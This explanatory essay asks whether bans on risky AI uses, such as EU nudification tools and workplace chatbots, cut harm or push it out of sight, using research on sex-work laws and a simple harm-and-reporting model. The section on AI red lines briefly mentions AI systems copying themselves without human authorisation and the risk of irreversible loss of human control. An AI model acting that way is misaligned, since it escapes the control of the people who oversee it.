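# Whether Banning Risky AI Uses Reduces Harm or Hides It

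## What a ban can change: the amount of harm and the amount that is seen

Governments, online platforms and employers sometimes ban risky uses of artificial intelligence (AI), AI tools or the release of new models. A ban can end the activity, but it can also move it to a foreign website or a private computer, where nobody keeps records and the people who get hurt have no obvious place to complain. Most bans probably do some of both, and much of the disagreement about them is over how much of the activity stops and how much moves.

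On 2 December 2026, the European Union began to ban nudification tools, AI services that turn a photograph of a real person into a fake sexual image without that person's consent. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that on the first morning of the ban, people in Germany and Italy could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites. The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, out of more than 38 million worldwide. Their main concession to the law appeared to be a checkbox or pop-up where users confirm that they have the pictured person's consent. Mantzarlis and a co-author also tested ten sites with a photorealistic image of a nonexistent person. None refused it on content grounds, and six produced a nude picture for free.

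One morning's check is little evidence of whether the ban will work, because the authorities had barely started enforcing it. In Germany the job falls to the Federal Network Agency, which has received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, as Koever (2026) reports in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*. Suppose all nine sites are gone in a year. Some of their visitors will have given up, but others will have found a smaller site that no journalist has listed, or installed a model at home. An official who counted open websites or complaints would see an improvement in either case. A ban can change both how much harm happens and how much of it is seen, so a drop in visible harm can be mistaken for a drop in actual harm.

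### Why sex work is the comparison

The AI bans are too new for anyone to have measured much, but sex work poses the same problem, and researchers have studied it for decades. It is a useful comparison because people sell sex in nearly every country, and the activity stays roughly the same under very different laws. Governments have banned the trade, banned parts of it, licensed it, or removed all criminal penalties.

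An abrupt rule change is better still. Shah's (2026) review of the economic research, *The illegal market for sex in the United States*, describes a district of East Java in Indonesia that criminalised sex work almost overnight while it stayed legal next door, and Rhode Island, where an unexpected court decision decriminalised indoor prostitution in 2003 and the state made it a crime again in 2009. Such cases let researchers compare the same place before and after the change, and compare it with neighbours where the law did not change. They are rare. Most changes apply to a whole country at once, which, as Shah points out, makes it hard to tell what would have happened otherwise.

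Most of the evidence is weaker than that. *Associations between sex work laws and sex workers' health* (Platt, Grenfell and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 134 studies and linked repressive policing to more violence and infection, but all of the studies were observational, so none could establish cause. The comparison is also morally limited, because two adults who agree to exchange sex for money are in a very different position from a woman whose colleague has uploaded her photo to a nudification site. If anything carries over, it is how people respond when an activity they want to continue becomes illegal.

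### Five ways to govern the same activity

Platt and colleagues sort the world's sex-work laws into five models. Each has a rough counterpart among the rules for AI.

*Full criminalisation* forbids selling sex, buying it and organising its sale. The United States is the usual example. According to Shah, sex work is illegal there apart from a few rural counties in Nevada and a recent change in Maine. The nearest AI counterpart is the law on fake intimate images in England and Wales. Since 29 June 2026, a section of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it a crime to make, adapt or supply a tool for generating such images, with up to three years in prison. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. Creating or requesting an image without consent was already an offence, so the law now covers both toolmakers and users. South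 Korea goes further against users. Bailie's (2026) briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, lists penalties there of up to seven years in prison for creating a sexually explicit deepfake and up to three for possessing, buying, saving or watching one.

*Partial criminalisation* leaves the central act legal but punishes some of what surrounds it. In England and Wales, two adults may legally exchange sex for money in private, but keeping a brothel and soliciting from a car are crimes, according to the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine's *Written submission from the Faculty of Public Health and Policy*, sent to a parliamentary committee in 2019. The AI equivalent is a law that punishes only distribution. Bailie describes Australia's federal offence in these terms. The crime is transmitting a sexually explicit deepfake, and having created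 the image is only an aggravating factor. Several Australian states have gone further.

A *purchase ban* punishes buying sex but not selling it. Sweden introduced the first in 1999, and people often call it the Nordic model. Countries with a purchase ban typically keep their laws against brothel-keeping, which Platt and colleagues note can catch sex workers who share a flat for safety. England and Wales had something like a purchase ban on nudification for a few months. The offence of creating or requesting an image came into force in early February 2026, as the law firm Wiggin noted in *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), but the offence aimed at toolmakers did not come into force until the end of June. In between, customers were breaking the law while the businesses serving them faced no matching offence. The reasons for sparing the seller differ, though, because supporters of a purchase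 ban see the seller of sex as the person harmed, and nobody sees a nudification company that way.

*Licensing* makes an activity legal only for those who meet certain conditions. Some countries, such as Germany, license sex work, with conditions that may include registration, regular health tests or working in an approved brothel. Anyone who cannot or will not meet the conditions remains outside the law, and in some countries that group includes migrants or people living with HIV. A licensed AI use is legal only on conditions such as registration, identity checks, logging or reporting. The EU's rules for "high-risk" AI, such as software for screening job applicants, come closest to this. They let companies sell such systems if the companies meet set duties, including record-keeping. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent legal guide, records that the EU postponed those duties by 12 or 16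 months, depending on the type of system, in the same 2026 law that added the nudification ban.

*Decriminalisation* removes the criminal penalties for an activity and leaves it subject to ordinary law. New Zealand did this for adult sex work in 2003. Its police still enforce the laws against violence and coercion, and workplace health and safety rules apply to brothels. Migrants without permanent residency still may not legally do sex work. Shah distinguishes decriminalisation, under which an activity is allowed because no law forbids it, from licensing, or "legalisation", under which a specific law allows it for those who comply with that law's terms. Most everyday AI use is already treated as decriminalised activities are. Asking a chatbot to draft a letter is not a specific offence, but fraud law applies if the letter is fraudulent. An employer takes the same approach by letting staff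 use any chatbot while enforcing the confidentiality rules that applied before chatbots existed.

Under all five models, coercion and the involvement of children are punished, so the dispute has always been about how to treat everything else. Real laws mix the models. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation behind the nudification ban, forbids companies to market tools intended for making non-consensual sexual images. It also forbids tools that lack adequate safeguards and for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, a test that also covers general chatbots. But a tool for making realistic nudes of identifiable people can stay on the market if its provider has a reliable way to collect and prove those people's consent. The ban therefore includes a licensing condition, which may explain all the consent checkboxes.

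### Moving, keeping quiet and dropping out of sight

A channel is the route by which a use happens, such as a company's chatbot, a foreign website or a program on a personal laptop. The advertising site Backpage was a channel for American sex work until the authorities closed it in 2018. *Displacement* means that a banned activity moves to another place, time, tool or provider instead of ending. Platt and colleagues found it in many studies of street sex work, where the threat of arrest drove women to work in more isolated places.

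*Underreporting* is the gap between the harms that happen and the harms people report. Shah cites research in which sex workers hesitate to go to the police after a crime because they expect blame or arrest, so crimes against them can go unrecorded.

*Visibility* is broader, covering how much overseers can learn about a use and its harms by any means, including reports, records and inspections. An inspector who visits a nudification site can see that it asks for consent but not whether it checks the answer. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators will need either full access to how these sites process uploaded pictures or legal protection to test them with real photographs that people have donated for the purpose.

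Displacement, underreporting and lost visibility often occur together, but each can occur alone. If users leave one website for another that keeps equally good logs, the activity has moved but overseers know as much as before. If a new penalty deters a user from reporting a harmful output because the report would be a confession, reporting falls even though no one has moved elsewhere. If a company deletes its logs, visibility falls without any change in how users or victims behave. A workplace ban usually combines all three. When a firm forbids chatbots and an employee keeps using one on her own phone, she is using what managers call shadow AI, meaning tools that staff use for work without the employer's approval. She is unlikely to file an incident report (a record of harm or near-harm involving an AI system) about a tool she was not supposed to use.

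### Hosted and open-weight models

A ban's effect on how much harm is seen depends a good deal on where the AI model runs. A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights", that training has set. Anyone who has the file can run the model.

The provider of a *hosted model* keeps the model file and runs it on its own computers, so it can log exchanges, refuse requests, or close a user's account. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the file, and anyone can download it and run it on their own machine. The developer cannot see how people use those copies or switch them off, and a user with some skill can alter the model to remove its safeguards.

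The EU regulation reflects this difference. For providers who keep control of a system, for instance through a web interface, its list of possible safeguards includes following up and reporting misuse. For open-source releases, it calls only for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer distributes the model. Koever adds that a person who deliberately modifies an open model, say by removing its protections, counts under the new rules as the maker of a new system and is liable for it. But that person may still be hard to find if they only use the modified model privately at home.

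Open models are already part of this trade. At least two of the websites that Mantzarlis examined sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, would undress a woman in response to a plain request, and that only 3% had any moderation (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026), a study of European members of parliament, argues that the production of sexual deepfakes has moved "into the shadows" since several large public collections closed, often with tools that people download and run locally. If so, the closures made production harder for outsiders to watch, but only a count could show whether the total grew.

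### Counting harms and reports

Let *s* be the share of uses that a ban stops. Only uses that end count towards *s*; a man who loses one nudification site and finds another has not stopped. Let *m* be the number by which the average harm per use is multiplied among the uses that remain. If they are half as harmful again as the average use before the ban, *m* is 1.5. Then:

harm after the ban = (1 − *s*) × *m* × harm before the ban

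Reports need one more number, the change in the reporting rate. Call it *k*, the share of harms that people report after the ban divided by the share they reported before:

reports after the ban = (1 − *s*) × *m* × *k* × reports before the ban

*k* need not be below 1. A new criminal offence may let victims report harm to the police when they previously could not. The concern is with bans that make reporting dangerous or pointless.

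In an invented example, people use an AI tool 1,000 times before a ban, 10% of the uses cause harm, and people report 40% of the harms. After the ban, 15% of the remaining uses cause harm, and people report only 10% of the harms. The table gives the results if half the uses stop and if only a fifth do.

| | Before the ban | Half the uses stop | A fifth of the uses stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000 | 500 | 800 |
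| Harms | 100 | 75 | 120 |
| Reports | 40 | 7.5 | 12 |

The ban reduces harm by a quarter if half the uses stop, but increases it by a fifth if only a fifth of them stop. Reports fall steeply in both cases, by 81% and 70% respectively, so a minister who had only the reports could announce a success either way. Dividing the reports by the reporting rate would give the actual number of harms (12 divided by 0.10 is 120 in the second case), but nobody knows the new rate. An analyst who assumed that the old 40% rate still held would estimate 30 harms from those 12 reports, a quarter of the real number.

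The dividing line between a ban that helps and one that hurts is the point where harm stays the same:

(1 − *s*) × *m* = 1, or equivalently *s* = 1 − 1/*m*

With *m* at 1.5, a ban has to stop more than a third of uses to do any good. If a ban stops 10% of uses, the rest need to become only 11% more harmful to cancel the gain. If it stops half, they must become twice as harmful, and if it stops 90%, ten times as harmful. A small increase in danger can therefore cancel the benefit of a ban that few people obey, but it takes a large one to cancel the benefit of a ban that ends most of the activity.

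*m* also has an upper limit. If 10% of uses cause harm before a ban, at most 100% can cause harm after it, so *m* cannot exceed 10 unless each harm becomes more serious. The limit is very low for nudification without consent, because almost every use already causes harm. A ban there reduces harm if it stops an appreciable share of uses, unless the remaining images become crueller or spread further. The limit is much higher for a chatbot at work, where most uses are harmless.

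The reason *m* rises also matters. One cause is *negative selection*, the tendency of a ban to deter cautious people first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the 1,000 uses come from careful people who cause harm 5% of the time and half from careless people who cause it 15% of the time. The average is 10%. If the ban deters only the careful people, and all of them, harm per use rises to 15%, so *m* is 1.5, although nobody behaves any worse than before. Total harm still falls from 100 to 75, because the careful people's 25 harms no longer occur and the careless people cause the same 75 as before. Selection alone can make the remaining users look alarming, but it cannot increase total harm.

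In the case where only a fifth of uses stop, total harm rises, which the loss of those uses alone can't explain. Losing 200 uses could lift the rate of harm from 10% to 12.5% at most, and only if all 200 had been harmless. The rest of the increase to 15% must come from people who now do the same thing in more dangerous conditions, or from newcomers who are riskier than those who left. Shah gives a similar account of the economics of criminalisation. It discourages people from taking part, which should shrink the market and with it the harm, but the harm can grow if those who stay take more risks or riskier people enter.

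*s* also changes over time. In the Indonesian case that Shah describes, the market shrank immediately after criminalisation, but five years later it was back to its original size, less organised and further underground. A study would therefore have found a large *s* in the first year and an *s* of about zero in the fifth.

The break-even condition does not include the reporting rate. That is correct for harm done in a single period, because an unreported injury hurts as much as a reported one. Over a longer period reports matter, because companies and regulators use them to find out what to fix. If a regulator opens an investigation once 20 reports describe the same fault, the fault will have hurt about 50 people by then when people report 40% of harms, and about 200 when they report 10%. A ban that reduces harm this year but also lowers the reporting rate can therefore delay a repair that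 would have reduced harm further next year.

The number of reports a ban can eliminate depends on how many people were filing before it. For sexual deepfakes in Europe, that may be very few. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, object that the EU's existing rules depend on victims finding and reporting the images themselves, while most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites that escape the strictest duties. A woman who never learns that an image of her exists cannot report it under any law. By contrast, if a ban drives people away from a company chatbot with complete logs and a complaints button, a lot of information is lost.

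## The view that bans mainly hide harm

Some people oppose bans because they expect that the activity will continue, that the ban will push people into more dangerous ways of doing it, and that the authorities will hear less about what goes wrong. Few of these opponents think the activity is harmless. Campaigners for sex workers have developed this argument in the most detail, and people who write about AI in offices, police forces and schools now make it in much the same words.

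### The case for decriminalising sex work

Amnesty International's *Policy on State Obligations to Respect, Protect and Fulfil the Human Rights* (2016) calls on governments to repeal all laws against selling sex, buying it or organising its sale when everyone involved is a consenting adult. Amnesty argues that such laws make sex workers "operate covertly in ways that compromise their safety".

Where organising sex work is a crime, a sex worker who hires a guard can be prosecuted, as can two who share a flat. Where buying sex is a crime, clients need to avoid the police. Amnesty International UK's Q&A, *Our policy to protect sex workers' human rights*, reports that clients regularly ask sex workers to come to their homes for this reason, instead of meeting somewhere the sex worker feels safer.

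The same laws discourage sex workers from reporting violence. A sex worker who goes to the police may face charges, lose her income, or find officers watching her to catch her clients. Officers can watch her even where only buying sex is illegal and she has committed no crime. A sex worker in Norway, where buying sex is illegal, told Amnesty, "You only call the police if you think you are going to die" (Amnesty International UK, *Sex workers must be able to live in safety*).

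Amnesty spent two years developing its policy on sex work and interviewed more than 200 people in Argentina, Hong Kong, Norway and Papua New Guinea. Interviews like these are good evidence of how a law puts people in danger, but they can't show how often that happens or how many people the law kept out of sex work.

Public-health workers also worry about whether they can find the people they are trying to help. Sebastian Kohn, of the Open Society Foundations' public health programme, said in Raw Story's *Rights -- not rescue* (2016) that criminalisation "only drives sex work underground, away from safety and services". Sex workers' organisations agree. The English Collective of Prostitutes, which supplied some of Amnesty's evidence, endorses the policy. In *The science is clear*, a post for the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance, Nyman draws on the review by Platt and colleagues to describe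 women rushing their checks on new clients and police arresting people who had come to report violence. Nyman's title overstates how settled the evidence is, since all the studies in the review were observational.

### Harm reduction

Amnesty lists harm reduction among the principles behind its policy. Advocates of harm reduction assume that some people will continue a risky activity whatever the law says, and try to make it less dangerous for them. The approach grew out of drug policy. In the 1980s, health workers in cities such as Amsterdam and Liverpool began giving clean needles to people who injected drugs, because shared needles were spreading hepatitis and HIV. They could do this without settling whether heroin should be legal, and it stayed illegal. Harm reduction can therefore work alongside a ban, provided the police leave the needle exchange alone. Amnesty goes further because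 it regards the criminal law as a major source of the danger in sex work.

*Prohibition Didn't Stop Alcohol Use. Will It Work With AI?* (Aniefuna, 2025) applies this view to chatbots in schools. Aniefuna's team at EdSurge, an education news site, held discussions with 17 teachers and asked some of them to plan lessons with AI. Some of the teachers' schools had blocked the main chatbot sites, but the team soon found workarounds. Aniefuna reasons that pupils do the same, and proposes that schools teach them to use chatbots responsibly and that teachers and pupils both be open about when they have used AI. Most of the teachers preferred guidance to bans, but the team did not measure what pupils did under either approach. The article's series had support from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, whose co-founder Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which has its own chatbot.

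### The same argument about AI at work

Shannon Belanger, a detective with the Broward Sheriff's Office in Florida, states the AI version of this view bluntly in Police1's *Why blanket AI bans create more risk than they prevent* (2026): "Blanket bans do not eliminate use. They eliminate transparency." He imagines an overloaded officer whose agency forbids AI. The officer pastes a report into a public chatbot on his own phone and doesn't notice that the chatbot has softened the description of a suspect and changed the meaning of a key point. The officer has also sent sensitive details to a system that doesn't meet police security standards. Belanger has led AI projects in policing, so he is not neutral, but his scenario is plausible.

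The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, has no such product to promote. Its 2023 guidance *Shadow IT*, which covers unapproved technology in general, tells employers not to punish staff who use it, because their colleagues would then keep quiet, leaving the employer with "even less visibility of the potential risks". In September 2026 the agency gave similar advice on AI, telling organisations to reduce shadow AI instead of trying to eliminate it because they cannot hope to block every tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. It also cited a figure that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved AI tools at work, from *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* by Microsoft, which sells the kind of AI tools that employers approve.

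A ban can also hide benefits. Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, complained that employees were finding good uses for chatbots but not telling their companies, mostly to stay out of trouble (Fortune, 2023).

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) extends the argument from bans to rules that sort AI systems by risk. In Paz's scenario, a regulator places strict duties on AI that makes hiring or credit decisions. A firm responds by splitting its system into several parts, such as a model that filters applicants, another that makes recommendations and a person who signs off, so that no single part counts as high-risk. Auditors check each part and find nothing wrong, but the parts together still discriminate. Smaller firms that can't afford to do this leave the market. The regulator sees good compliance figures, but Paz writes that "the absence of visible violations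 does not imply the absence of harm".

Paz offers no data and names no case, although he says people have observed the pattern repeatedly. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems, so there is little European practice to check the scenario against yet. The scenario also counts against licensing at least as much as against bans, because the firm in it is avoiding the conditions for selling or using a system.

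### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Demand outlasts the ban.
2. Substitutes are easy to reach.
3. The substitutes have fewer safeguards.
4. People who break a rule do not report trouble.
5. Overseers who learn less protect less.

If demand lasts and substitutes are easy to reach, few uses stop, so *s* is small. Weaker safeguards raise the harm per use, so *m* is above 1. Silence lowers the reporting rate, so *k* is below 1.

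Demand for a banned activity is most likely to last when the activity meets a need that the ban leaves unmet. Amnesty observes that many people sell sex because they are poor or because they lack permission to do other work, and a law against sex work solves neither problem. Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals, almost all of whom used AI to interpret diagrams, tables and other visual material. Eight worked for companies that banned generative AI, and five of those eight admitted using it secretly. Their need was unusually strong, so other office workers may be more likely to comply. The premise that demand lasts fits bans on general-purpose tools that help people through a heavy workload. It fails when interest is casual, as it may be for someone who tries a nudification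 site after seeing an advert, or when something else meets the need. An employer who bans public chatbots but supplies a good approved one may find that most staff comply.

The premise that users can turn to substitutes best fits bans that cover only certain devices or networks. Three people in the study by Cha and colleagues used AI on their personal laptops instead, and a pupil whose school blocks a chatbot can open it on a phone at home. The premise would be false of a ban that reached every practical channel, or one that left only channels requiring more money, skill or patience than most users have. An open-weight image model is a substitute for a nudification website, but installing one is more trouble than opening a web page.

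A substitute is more dangerous when it lacks protections that people had before. A sex worker who moves from a shared flat to a client's home, for example, loses the protection of having colleagues nearby. A Tech Policy Press article on therapy-like chatbots, which argues for regulation, accepts that frustrated users may turn to unregulated providers without the same safeguards. The premise that the substitute is more dangerous therefore fits bans on hosted tools with real protections, but not bans on most nudification sites, because a man who moves from one site without effective safeguards to another is no more dangerous than before.

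Belanger's comparison makes this premise look stronger than it is. He compares the officer under a ban with one whose agency provides its own AI assistant, trained on its policies and state law. The fairer comparison is with an agency that has neither a ban nor an approved tool, where an overloaded officer would probably paste his report into the same public chatbot. Much of the difference between Belanger's two officers comes from the approved tool, which an agency could provide while banning all others.

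The premise about silence fits best when the person breaking the rule is also the main witness to the harm. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) recounts that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that staff had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. An employee who did the same after the ban would have good reason not to mention it. The premise fails if someone else can see the harm and is free to complain, or if the authorities credibly promise not to punish people who come forward.

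Some people would hide their AI use even without a ban. Workers in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) worried that colleagues might judge them if they disclosed using AI. One of the blind professionals, whose company allowed only selected models, described their AI use vaguely for fear that the details would bring new restrictions. In January 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux operating system's core, wrote that people who submit careless AI output will not label it, so documentation on declaring AI-generated code "is for good actors". Lifting a ban removes one reason to hide AI use, but the most careless users may be the last to disclose it.

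The final premise is that overseers would use the information well. Amnesty expects sex workers who no longer fear prosecution to help the police identify traffickers, but it also reports that crimes against sex workers often go under-investigated. Losing complaints does less harm if the police would have ignored them. Overseers may also have other ways to find out. The NCSC recommends network scanning as well as a no-blame culture, and a regulator can test a public website without a user's report. The premise is strongest where a ban keeps information from someone who could fix the problem, such as an employer's security team or the company that hosts a model.

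### What they would still forbid

Supporters of this view still want some bans. Amnesty International insists on criminal penalties for trafficking, forced labour and violence, and for involving children in commercial sex. It does not claim that anyone has a human right to buy sex, and it would let states restrict sexual images in public advertising. It wants to replace "catch-all offences" with laws against exploitation and abuse.

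Belanger likewise wants to forbid particular acts instead of a whole technology. He argues that officers should never put evidence, investigative material or personal information into a public AI system, and that they should face clear consequences for misuse. But this gives an officer who has pasted a witness's name into a chatbot a reason to hide it, so these narrower bans bring back some of the silence Belanger complains about. They still cover fewer uses, and an approved tool would give officers less reason to break them.

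Amnesty International's *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems* (2026) also asks states to ban stand-alone generative AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators, that were built through unlawful mass collection of data from the web. Its research covered models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, so the ban could reach many of the most popular tools. The ban is consistent with Amnesty's position on sex work if the harm lies in the collection itself, which companies carry out without the consent of the people affected. But people would still want chatbots, and anyone who has already downloaded Meta's Llama could keep using it. Amnesty's announcement does not discuss what everyone else would use instead.

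### Would the argument count against every law?

The most serious objection is that people break every law, so an argument from hidden lawbreaking seems to count against all laws. Taggart Tech's *GenAI* (2026), an essay by a former debate coach, presents the usual speeches for and against banning generative AI without endorsing either. The speaker against a ban says, "You can't name a ban that successfully stops a behavior". The speaker then considers the retort that we should not ban murder either, but replies that murder directly harms another person and using a chatbot is not equivalent.

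Nudification directly harms another person, so someone who holds this view would need a different argument for it. The claim that bans mainly hide harm is wrong. Governments banned leaded petrol for cars, and no country has sold it since 2021. Drivers had never wanted the lead itself, and unleaded petrol served them just as well.

A better answer is that the argument is about degree. Nearly every ban fails to stop some uses, so its effect depends on how many it does stop, how much worse the others become, and who is left to report them. Few people want to commit murder, and a ban can't drive them away from a safer, supervised kind because none exists. The person who calls the police is also rarely the murderer. *m* therefore stays close to 1, and a law that deters even a small share of murders reduces harm. A ban on office chatbots may differ in all these respects.

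Amnesty also argues that criminalisation violates sex workers' rights, including their rights to health, housing and security. Someone who accepts this could oppose a purchase ban even if it reduced overall harm. Belanger, Aniefuna and the NCSC do not claim that bans violate AI users' rights, so their case depends on the bans' consequences.

The argument that bans mainly hide harm has to be made separately for each ban. It can also become impossible to disprove, because anyone who expects people to hide their use can read every fall in visible use as a sign that they are hiding it. A fair test needs a measure that doesn't rely on people admitting their use to whoever might punish them, such as an anonymous survey of the same workplaces before and after a ban.

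## The view that bans reduce harm even if some use goes into hiding

Supporters of a ban can accept that it will push some uses into hiding and still expect it to reduce harm overall, because they think it will stop enough uses to outweigh any extra harm from the rest. Many also think a government should declare certain acts wrong regardless of how the ban affects harm. Sweden's ban on buying sex is the best-known attempt to act on these beliefs, and campaigners for international limits on AI reason in a similar way.

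### Why Sweden punishes only the buyer

In 1995 an official Swedish inquiry proposed making it a crime both to buy and to sell sex, but the plan to punish sellers drew heavy criticism and never became law. The ban that took effect on 1 January 1999 came from a bill on violence against women and applied only to buyers.

The Swedish government (2010) later explained in an official evaluation of the law that without demand there would be no prostitution, so the state should deter the men who pay. Fewer buyers would also make Sweden less attractive to foreign groups that organise prostitution. Writing from a Swedish ministry, Ekberg (2004) called demand the "root cause" in *The Swedish Law That Prohibits the Purchase of Sexual Services*.

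Sweden's government has argued that it would be unreasonable to prosecute people who sell sex, since they are usually the weaker party and often victims of exploitation. Exempting them was also meant to let them ask for help to leave prostitution without fear of prosecution. When France copied the law in 2016, the member of parliament who presented the bill said that a seller could now report a client who attacked her or insisted on unprotected sex.

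Banning only the purchase partly answers the objection that bans silence witnesses. If a sale is illegal for both sides, both have a reason to keep quiet, but under a purchase ban only the buyer does. Sellers of sex may still fear eviction or deportation, as Amnesty found in Norway. Buyers can also be witnesses. In 2022 the Netherlands made it a crime to buy sex from someone the buyer has serious reason to think is a trafficking victim, and critics warned that clients who saw signs of abuse might stop reporting them.

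### Did prostitution in Sweden shrink?

The 2010 evaluation concluded that street prostitution had halved since 1999 because of the ban. The inquiry was not neutral, since the government had told it to assume that the ban would stay, but its main argument is still worth considering. Before the ban, street prostitution was about equally common in the capitals of Sweden, Norway and Denmark. By 2008, Norway and Denmark each had about three times as many people selling sex on the street as Sweden. Online prostitution had grown in all three countries, apparently no faster in Sweden, so the inquiry doubted that the Swedish street trade had simply moved online. It also considered a large, entirely unknown market unlikely because sellers have to advertise.

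The comparison with the neighbours matters because the inquiry found only that prostitution as a whole had "at least not increased", and inferred that it would have grown without the ban. Agustin (2010), in *Swedish evaluation of law banning purchase of sex*, objected that the inquiry had used wrong figures for Danish street prostitution, which would undermine that inference. Dodillet and Östergren (2011), in *The Swedish Sex Purchase Act*, wrote that Sweden has several other laws against prostitution. If so, the purchase ban may not be the only cause of any fall.

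Even the halving is uncertain. The Scottish Government's *Evidence assessment of the impacts of the criminalisation* (2017) lists Swedish estimates of 650 women on the street in 1995 and 300 to 430 in 2008, a fall of between 34% and 54%. In Stockholm the number fell 36%, from 280 in 1998 to 180 in 2008, according to The Local's *Sweden's prostitution law a success* (2010). The Scottish review also records that street prostitution almost vanished when the ban began, so some of it must have come back, as the whole market did in the Indonesian district that Shah describes. Swedish street prostitution was still well below its old level after ten years, however.

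The ban probably did reduce street prostitution. Its effect on the total amount of prostitution is much less clear, because the inquiry had little information about indoor sales and the police rarely pursued buyers there. The inquiry also concluded that violence had not increased as feared. It noted that people still selling sex were critical of the ban and considered this unsurprising, but they were best placed to know whether the work had become more dangerous.

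Even a small reduction in some AI uses might be worthwhile. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes how two researchers reversed a setting in a drug-discovery program so that it rewarded toxicity. Within hours, the program had listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules while running on a 2015 laptop. Anderljung and Hazell would make such models available only through a hosted service that can filter and log requests. Some people could still train their own models, but Anderljung and Hazell argue that it is better if fewer people can do harm. This is persuasive where a single use could kill many people, because going into hiding could hardly make the remaining users much more dangerous.

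### The French ban in court

A group of 261 sex workers challenged the French law at the European Court of Human Rights. Several said that losing clients had forced them to accept men or practices they would once have refused, and one reported that the price of an hour had fallen from €200 to €100. This is a difficulty for supporters of the ban because the law was meant to reduce demand. If sellers become poorer and less able to refuse, a rise in *s* can itself raise *m*, the harm done by each remaining use.

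France's national human rights commission predicted some of this in 2014, when it warned that the ban would push sellers into more remote places and mainly affect the visible street trade. A government evaluation in 2019 found that street prostitution had decreased, indoor prostitution had increased and most contact now began online. But nobody had collected reliable figures before the law, so the evaluators could not tell how much of the change the law had caused.

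In July 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in *M.A. and Others v. France* that France's 2016 ban on buying sex did not violate the right to respect for private life. The judges accepted that sex workers face serious dangers, but noted that these existed before the ban. They found no agreement on whether the dangers came from the ban, from prostitution itself or from wider social conditions. European countries also disagree about how to treat prostitution, so the Court gave the French parliament wide discretion. It told France to keep the ban under constant review.

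The judgment therefore permits purchase bans without finding that they work. Diplomat Magazine's *Geneva and Strasbourg on the same line about purchase of sexual acts* (2024) reports that Reem Alsalem, the UN's special rapporteur on violence against women, welcomed it. Another UN rapporteur, however, had told the Court that such laws stop sex workers from protecting themselves. Verfassungsblog's *Sex Work Can't Buy Human Rights* (2024) criticised the judges for relying on national discretion and the lack of a European consensus. This criticism has some merit, because France had failed to collect the figures that could have settled the question, and the resulting uncertainty worked in its favour.

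The effect of a purchase ban is also hard to isolate in this case, because the same French law abolished the offence of soliciting, which the police had used against sellers. Everyone in the case welcomed that change. If sellers are now more willing to go to the police, decriminalisation may be the reason.

### Red lines for AI

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours too dangerous to allow "under any circumstances". More than 300 prominent people have signed, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The organisers do not insist on any particular list, but their examples include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, generating images of child sexual abuse, and building systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation.

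*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that fines and prison sentences cannot deter an irreversible loss of human control, so developers should have to show before release that a system will not cross a red line. It concedes that developers of today's language models probably could not show this. A strict red line, taken literally, could therefore keep many of those models off the market.

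Campaigners respond to the problem of displacement by arguing that a treaty would stop companies from moving to countries with weaker rules. But they need the main AI powers to join, and the campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Donald Trump told the UN in September 2026 that his country would have no part in any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology. On 24 November the UN secretary-general was still asking governments to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

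Existing national prohibitions mostly cover what people do with an AI system, not what the system is able to do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that prohibitions on use outnumber prohibitions on capabilities by nearly four to one in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no developer of the most advanced models. The authorities therefore usually have to wait until someone does harm before they can act.

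### Changing norms and cutting off money

A ban may also change what people think is acceptable. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, wants "bright-line rules" against uses such as emotion detection, social scoring and sexual deepfakes. Its *Ban or Restrict Local Government Use of Harmful AI Technologies* argues that such rules would make clear that the public decides how AI is used.

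Sweden's ban on buying sex offers some support for this view. In three surveys after the ban, more than 70% of people approved of it, and attitudes in Norway and Denmark did not shift in the same way. Police officers told the 2010 inquiry that buyers worried more about their families finding out than about the penalty. The share of men who admitted ever having bought sex also fell, but that is weaker evidence than it looks. Because the question covers past purchases, the true share should fall only slowly, as younger men replace older ones in the surveys. A quick fall would suggest that some men had stopped admitting it, which would still be a sign of a changed norm, though not of fewer purchases.

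Bans can also hurt businesses that depend on other companies. A nudification company that wants to grow needs advertising, web hosting and a way to take payments. A ban gives respectable firms a strong reason to refuse to provide these services, and gives investors a reason to stay away. Some customers will not bother with an unfamiliar payment method, so sales should fall even if the site stays open.

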